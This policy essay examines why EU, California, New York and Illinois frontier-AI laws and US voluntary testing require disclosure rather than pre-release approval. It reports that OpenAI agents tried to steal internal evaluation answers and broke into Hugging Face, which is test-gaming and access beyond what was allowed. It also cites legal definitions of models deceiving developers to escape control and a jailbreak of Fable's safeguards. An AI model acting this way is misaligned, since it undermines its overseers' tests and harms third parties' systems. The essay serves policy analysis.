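The same language model could be part of a spam filter, a chatbot and software that ranks job applicants. Its developer cannot assess it for every use, because other companies will decide on many of those uses later. Those companies know what their products are for, but usually know little about how the developer trained the model. The legislators therefore defined such models by their generality and set them "apart from the notion of AI systems" (*Recital 97*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls the result a parallel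 governance track.

This explains why models needed their own rules, but not why those rules don't require officials to check models before release. A tester can find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks without knowing who its customers will be. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to assess such risks before release.

### The negotiations of 2021 to 2023

The Commission published its proposal on April 21, 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it had no rules for general-purpose models. It combined prohibitions with a conformity assessment system adapted from product-safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains.

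The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its own draft in December 2022. The draft would have extended requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Providers would again have assessed their own compliance.

Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for "foundation models", an overlapping term for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Parliament wanted providers to meet the duties before putting a model on the market and to register it in an EU database. Of the three positions, this came closest to a check before release, but providers would judge their own compliance and officials would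 have no period in which to object.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of these rules. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter ones. The three governments' joint paper supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would have had no sanctions at first. Developers would also have had to produce model cards, short documents describing their models.

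The paper gave two reasons. The governments did not want to introduce untested norms, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. They also argued, in a passage quoted by TechInformed, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" and that the risks lay in the applications. The second argument works well for software that ranks job applicants, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it. It is much weaker for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because anyone who obtains the model gets that ability, whatever the developer intended.

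The final talks began at 3 p.m. on December 6, 2023, and negotiators had settled the rules for models when they broke off 22 hours later. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, since the most capable models would face binding duties to test for and reduce risks. The three governments got part of what they wanted, because the final Act uses codes of practice to fill in the details. The deal also created the AI Office and its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

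The legislators never formally rejected a waiting period for models, because none of the three institutions had included one in its position. The negotiators met in private, though, and informal drafts may have gone further. Some reasons for keeping the rules light are on record, including the joint paper's arguments. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that parts of industry and some member states wanted to limit the model rules to transparency to protect innovation.

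The reasons the law has no waiting period must be inferred. Habit probably mattered, since the negotiators were adding to a law that relied on makers' own checks. The politics of late 2023 probably mattered more. Three large member states opposed any statutory duties for these models, so supporters of regulation had to focus on keeping the duties they had. A waiting period would also have required someone to review the models, and the AI Office did not exist yet.

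### Is supervision after release enough?

The first argument for the present system is that early notice should normally give the Commission months to use its powers before a very large model is released. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or switch the model off within hours. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a model, so the Commission would still need its powers after release even if it had reviewed the model first. A compulsory wait would also delay every harmless model to catch the occasional dangerous one.

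This case is much weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), one of the framework's founding texts, defines a recall as a measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" from its users. Unlike a manufacturer recalling faulty toasters, a developer can't collect files that thousands of people have downloaded and copied, and fining the developer wouldn't retrieve them.

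EU legislators recognized a version of this problem in the Omnibus's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures. But the European Parliament and Council explain that these measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. This is fair to providers, who can't fix everything after release, but it means the law requires the least correction in the cases where a check before release would be most useful.

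The other objection is that harm may occur before the Commission checks a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but the Commission asked most of them after the damage had occurred.

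Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Uuk's summary of their demands does not include a waiting period. Better verification would arguably have to come before a waiting period, since officials who cannot check a developer's test results would gain little from an extra thirty days with them.

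Making companies wait before release would not prevent every accident. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a test environment, and a rule about release dates does not cover a company's own testing. Supervision after release seems defensible for models that stay on a company's servers, if the AI Office has enough staff to act quickly. For models whose weights are published, it leaves a gap that only a check before release could fill.

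### What an EU objection window would need

Giving regulators a window to object before a model's release would require amending the AI Act. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, because it has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation, and Parliament and the Council would both have to adopt it. The Omnibus went through this process in less than a year. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament voted on June 16, 2026, the Council agreed on June 29, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on July 8. The original Act took more than three years. An amendment that made companies wait would probably meet more resistance than the Omnibus, since one of the Omnibus's main effects was to give companies more time.

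The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that improve the working of the single market. The European Parliament and Council justified using it by pointing out that some member states were already exploring national AI rules, which could have split the market. Supporters of a pre-release waiting period could likewise argue that one European period is better than 27 national ones.

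The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on this argument. In 2000 it annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. But in 2014 it upheld an EU agency's emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Article 114 can therefore support a power to stop companies from doing something. A window solely for national security would be harder to defend, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

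EU measures must be proportionate, meaning that they suit their aim and go no further than necessary. A developer would argue that the Commission can already issue an emergency order against a dangerous model, which burdens nobody else. The Commission could reply that it may not have the evidence for such an order in time, since the code of practice lets some companies send their full test results after release. A waiting period before release would therefore have to start when the Commission receives those results, because the existing Article 52 notice would give officials too little to review. A short wait that ends automatically and applies only to models that would be hard to withdraw would be easier to defend than an open-ended one for every model above 10^25 FLOP.

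Legislators would also have to decide how to treat later versions. They could start from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, that term excludes changes the provider planned and assessed in advance.

The regulator would have to issue any objection as a formal decision with reasons, after giving the developer a chance to respond. The developer could then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months, and could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The objection would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it at the developer's request. In US merger review, by contrast, the government has to sue to block a deal.

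EU merger law already has an objection window. The Commission usually has 25 working days for a first review of a large merger, and the companies may not complete the merger during that time. If the Commission misses the deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. This would help with drafting a similar window for AI, but merger law rests on different treaty articles, so it would not settle what the legal basis for an AI window would be.

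### Why the Commission could not create one alone

The Commission can change parts of the AI Act on its own through delegated acts, but only where the Act allows it. Article 97, as amended by the Omnibus, lists every provision that does. For general-purpose models, the Commission can change the compute threshold, the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, and the details of the required documentation. None of the listed provisions concerns when a model may be released. The treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law to Parliament and the Council, and a mandatory waiting period before release would very likely count as essential.

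One provision on the list, Article 43, lets the Commission require outside assessment before sale for more kinds of high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission would first have to consider how well self-assessment was working and whether the notified bodies that carry out outside assessments had the capacity. This power applies only to high-risk systems, not to models.

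Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

The Commission may also adopt implementing acts, which set out how existing duties work in practice. Article 56 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) lets it set "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code of practice is late or inadequate. Neither article requires a provider to wait for an official's answer, so rules for carrying them out could hardly add that requirement.

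The code of practice is legally even weaker. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) calls it a voluntary tool, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". If a future version asked companies to wait thirty days after submitting their test results before releasing a model, companies that had not signed could still release at once, and signatories could withdraw.

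Under Article 93, the Commission can make a delay binding on a single provider if that provider offers, during a structured dialogue, to postpone a release while it adds safeguards. The Commission cannot use this procedure to impose a delay the provider has not offered.

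## Why do California, New York and Illinois require publication and not permission?

The three American states with laws on frontier models also let developers decide when to release them. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and what they found when they tested a new model. State officials receive some other reports confidentially, but none of the laws lets them postpone a release.

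Defenders of this approach argue that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in methods that don't work, while delay may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

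That is a good reason to collect evidence, but it doesn't explain why officials should get it no earlier than the public gets the model. The drafting history explains the timing better.

### What the three laws require

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties, and the main fines apply only to them. A start-up with little revenue would still have to publish a short report on a new frontier model, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

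A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

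The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes the same fines and audit date in the signed law.

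| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Published "in detail", reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly |
| Transparency report | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
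| Alert if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Statement of who owns and runs the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
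| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the Attorney General for incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The framework is a company's general plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the test results that would make the company treat a model as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The laws let the company choose these thresholds and safeguards.

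The transparency report covers a particular model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that most large developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

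### Publishing on the day of release

All three laws require a developer to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A developer could therefore post the report and release the model to customers at the same moment, without any official having seen the report. A developer that publishes a week early does not have to wait for comments either.

Developers must also publish a new report for each "substantially modified" version. In principle, this covers later versions better than the EU's single notice for a whole family of models. But each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is large enough to require a new report.

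A model also does not need a transparency report while it stays inside the company. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation. A company's own engineers could use a new model for months before the public hears of it. Officials should learn something about the risks from regular summaries of internal use, but the company does not have to send one before that use begins.

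California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The office cannot order a developer to delay or withdraw a model. SB 53 mentions injunctions only for employees who face retaliation after raising concerns. The Attorney General could perhaps seek an injunction under California's general law against unfair business practices, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. But the state would have to show that the company was breaking the law, and releasing a model without official approval is not illegal.

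One provision of New York's law resembles licensing, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois has nearly the same rule. But the statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and contains nothing about how dangerous a model is. Neither law requires officials to approve the statement or lets them reject it. A developer that fails to file risks a fine of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

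New York's new office can also write rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026. That text lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the office could probably demand a copy of every framework. A rule that made developers wait for approval would go well beyond reporting and publication.

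Illinois requires an annual audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such mandate in any state. The auditor sees unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company. It checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency rules and followed its own framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit is annual and not tied to model releases, a model could be in use for most of a year before an auditor looked at how the company had handled it.

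### What binds a developer

Kodama and Chen explain that the commitments in the framework are binding and that California can fine a large developer that breaks them. A developer can therefore put itself under a waiting period. If it promises to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release, and then releases a model after ten days, it has broken SB 53 and faces a fine of up to $1 million.

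The company can also drop the promise by changing its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify the change, so it could arguably drop the promise, release the model the next day and publish the change weeks later. A court might decide that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but the text of the law leaves room for argument.

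Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that this leaves a large gap because no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. The first point follows from the laws' texts, under which a company complies by following its own framework, even a weak one. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones.

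The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company would take a legal risk if it found that its model could help build a biological weapon and then published a summary in its transparency report that implied the opposite. But it could describe the danger accurately, release the model anyway and still satisfy the publication rules, unless its own framework forbade the release.

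The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Publicity may matter more than the fines, especially for companies that sell to banks and governments.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the means to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer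 could not have released the model.

Even this bill did not require permission. The developer would have judged the risk itself and had up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance. An Attorney General who disagreed would have had to go to court. But the court could have considered whether the release was too dangerous, which is not at issue under SB 53.

Unusually, eight of California's members of Congress opposed the state bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, summarizes his objection as concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom argued in his veto message that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models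 might prove just as dangerous.

That is a reasonable criticism of training compute as a trigger. But it can't have been the whole reason for the veto, because SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, also starts at 10^26 operations. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what it requires of developers.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended an approach with "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53, a narrower bill, based on their advice. In July 2025, his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the result as the first transparency requirement of its kind in the country. A California State Assembly committee analysis that September called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

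People with very different views of AI could also agree on transparency. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published a proposal to have developers share safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Regulators would not have had to approve them. The aim was to let scientists and the public examine the arguments and respond.

The legislature made SB 53 even less demanding before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to build up their business. The final law doesn't require them. A later California Legislature analysis says amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from whistleblower protections. Instead of publishing their assessments of risks from internal use,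 developers would send the state confidential summaries of them.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he criticizes late amendments that limited the new protections to employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who believes that a release is dangerous but legal is less protected.

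California probably chose publication mainly because Wiener had already lost a bill that regulated the release decision, and the governor's experts had offered him one that Newsom could sign. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the law firm Fisher Phillips reported that analysts gave it a better chance than its predecessor because it replaced engineering mandates with disclosure and followed the governor's blueprint.

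### New York's lost ban

New York's legislature went further than California's in June 2025, when it passed the first version of the RAISE Act. This version also required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it included a ban similar to the one in SB 1047. A developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. A Lawfare article defending the bill described critical harm as a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the state could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

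Opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. An article in City Journal (2025) argued that the real danger of biological and chemical weapons came from access to materials, not from AI models, and that the bill would turn a technical problem into a bureaucratic burden. This argument has some force for weapons that require a laboratory, but it is much weaker for cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer and a capable model.

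The Lawfare article argued for the bill on political grounds, saying that if modest laws like this one failed, the likely result was a worse law or none. The opposition was well funded. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year, and named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents.

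Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. New York governors often do this, and the agreed changes then pass as a separate "chapter amendment". In this case the amendment repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) records that much of the new text came from California's law. The 72-hour deadline survived, but the ban did not, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. (The original text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so on paper the ban seems to have been law for about a week in March 2026.)

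Hochul presented the final law as a common standard with California while Congress failed to act. A shared standard lets companies write one framework and one report for both states. But New York also adopted California's bargain, including the decision not to regulate the release itself.

Illinois built on the same text. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and said it made the state a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory research center at George Washington University, sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. The audits restored a check that California had dropped a year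 earlier, but none of the three states restored the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

### The first year of SB 53

Only California's law has been in force during 2026, and it has produced little public information. Developers publish their frameworks and system cards on their websites, but incident reports and summaries of internal use are confidential. Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual report on incidents until January 1, 2027. That report will include only anonymous totals.

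An early dispute concerned OpenAI's compliance with its own framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as high-risk under that framework, and critics alleged that it then released the model without all the safeguards the rating required. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, a February 2026 post on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, repeated the allegation. OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. No enforcement action appears to have become public. The blog is a weak source for the facts, but the dispute illustrates how unclear wording makes it harder to prove that a company broke a rule it wrote itself.

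The July break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious test of SB 53's reporting rule. OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to an internal cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

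The law's definitions largely explain this. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-in came nowhere near these thresholds.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The behavior must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The state's conclusion is less obvious under this part of the definition, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not inviting them to escape. Officials may have decided that the agents had not deceived OpenAI, or that the episode did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough.

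New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. A similar break-in would not meet that definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not start. The transparency report would not have helped either, since one of the models was still unreleased. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore calls for better rules on sharing information.

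In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development. These changes would close part of the gap that the break-in exposed, but they would not give the state any control over release. OpenAI had meanwhile voluntarily paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had better security controls (Fortune, 2026).

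Wiener, by contrast, said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. He has a good case on reporting, because the bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on dangerous releases did not apply to testing, so prevention would have depended on whether the required safeguards worked.

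In September, Wiener joined Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech in asking AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Singer and colleagues, who call SB 53 a "critical first step", want California to make sure it hears about serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can test models independently. They also expect many governments to want assurance, before allowing a model's release, that its developer has tested it properly. SB 53 could supply some of the evidence for such a decision, but California would need a new law to make a developer wait for that decision.

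## Has voluntary government testing become a waiting period in practice?

In June 2026 the US government twice kept most of the public from using a new frontier model, although no law required developers to wait before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Anthropic withdrew it. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Both companies had been letting the government test their models for almost two years.

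### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following June, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave its researchers access to major new models before and after release to test for dangerous abilities and suggest safeguards. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, many other leading developers followed in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

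Neither institute can veto a release, even when the developer disagrees with its findings. CAISI belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate companies, and the 2024 announcement set no minimum number of days for testing.

Some opponents of regulation thought these agreements were enough. The James Madison Institute cited a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would share a model with CAISI a few weeks before release if it had materially new abilities. Officials could then look for threats and coordinate a response without any new law. The institute warned that a "regulatory choke point" would become a tool of political power for later administrations.

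### Executive Order 14409

The government soon wanted a more formal arrangement. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from a left-leaning think tank, the change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

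1. The government measures models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
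4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

On paper, this lets officials and selected organizations use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get access to it. Another section of the order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. Section 3 contains no approval step and no criteria for rejecting a model.

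The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define these partners or limit how long they may have the model to themselves. A developer and the government might never agree to release it more widely. The law firm Fenwick advised that the delay before public release could exceed 30 days.

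Suppose a developer gives officials a model on September 1 and lets them have the full 30 days, so trusted partners receive it on October 1. The order allows the partners to have it for 12 days before the public does, which would mean a public release on October 13, six weeks after the government received the model. It also allows them to have it for three months, which would delay the public release until January.

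Thirty days is also a maximum, whereas merger law normally sets a minimum. A developer could give officials five days with a model and still meet the terms of section 3.

Under its final clause, the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause covers only what officials may do under section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, the Center for American Progress saw a "stark contradiction" with the order. The action was in tension with the order's promise, but it did not breach the text.

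Under another clause, nobody can use the order to enforce rights against the government in court. If officials asked a developer to wait 40 days, the developer could not sue them for exceeding the 30-day limit.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but canceled the ceremony over concerns that this version "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Accounts of that draft differ. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that it contained a mandatory 90-day review before release and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Fenwick and Just Security also mention a cut from 90 days to 30, but not a change from compulsory to voluntary review. According to Just Security, press reports described the shorter period as critical to calming the industry.

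The 90-day figure therefore seems solid, but the evidence that the review was mandatory is weaker. A compulsory review would also have needed a statutory basis, and Just Security notes that the signed order does not invoke one. The draft may still have made the review mandatory, since a draft can contain rules that would fail in court.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute and private organizations helped Anthropic's staff test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the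 safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for a wide range of dangerous requests.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

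The order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

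Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report. But the company also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department restricting the model also employed researchers who thought well of its safeguards. Early testing had given Anthropic useful advice but no assurance that it could keep its model on the market.

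The government emphasizes cooperation more in its account. On June 26, the Commerce Department let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models". Bove (2026) reported that when the department lifted all the controls on June 30, Lutnick wrote publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said in his letter to the company that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

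Anthropic also trained a new classifier for its product, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Some reports say 18 because they count only to the end of the controls. In his final letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that exporting the models "no longer required" a license. Under US rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export. So during the 18 days of controls, Anthropic needed an actual license before foreigners could use its two models.

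The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department probably used its power to inform a company privately that it needs an export license. The department has regularly used this power to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests the export rules were poorly suited to the models.

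*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in Transformer, called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. This criticism of the procedure is fair, because the government published neither a threshold nor its evidence. But the order named two models and did not make other developers wait, so it was an emergency order, like the European Commission's interim measures.

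### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested on June 16 that the ban on Fable might preview how the administration would regulate AI. In the next case, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

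The Center for American Progress quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. By that account, most users waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

OpenAI described the limited preview as a government request, and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It said it had agreed because it thought the preview was the best route to broader availability. That wording suggests OpenAI did not feel free to launch to everyone the same day. Nobody outside the talks knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused, but a competitor's models were still under export controls, and OpenAI had good reason to take that into account.

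The delay also came at a stage for which the June order sets no time limit. OpenAI had already given the models to trusted partners, so the 30 days of government access could not limit how long the public waited. Officials had not yet finished designing the framework the order called for.

### The unpublished framework

That framework was due on August 1. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations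 from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for the UK institute because its testing depends on developers sharing their models with it.

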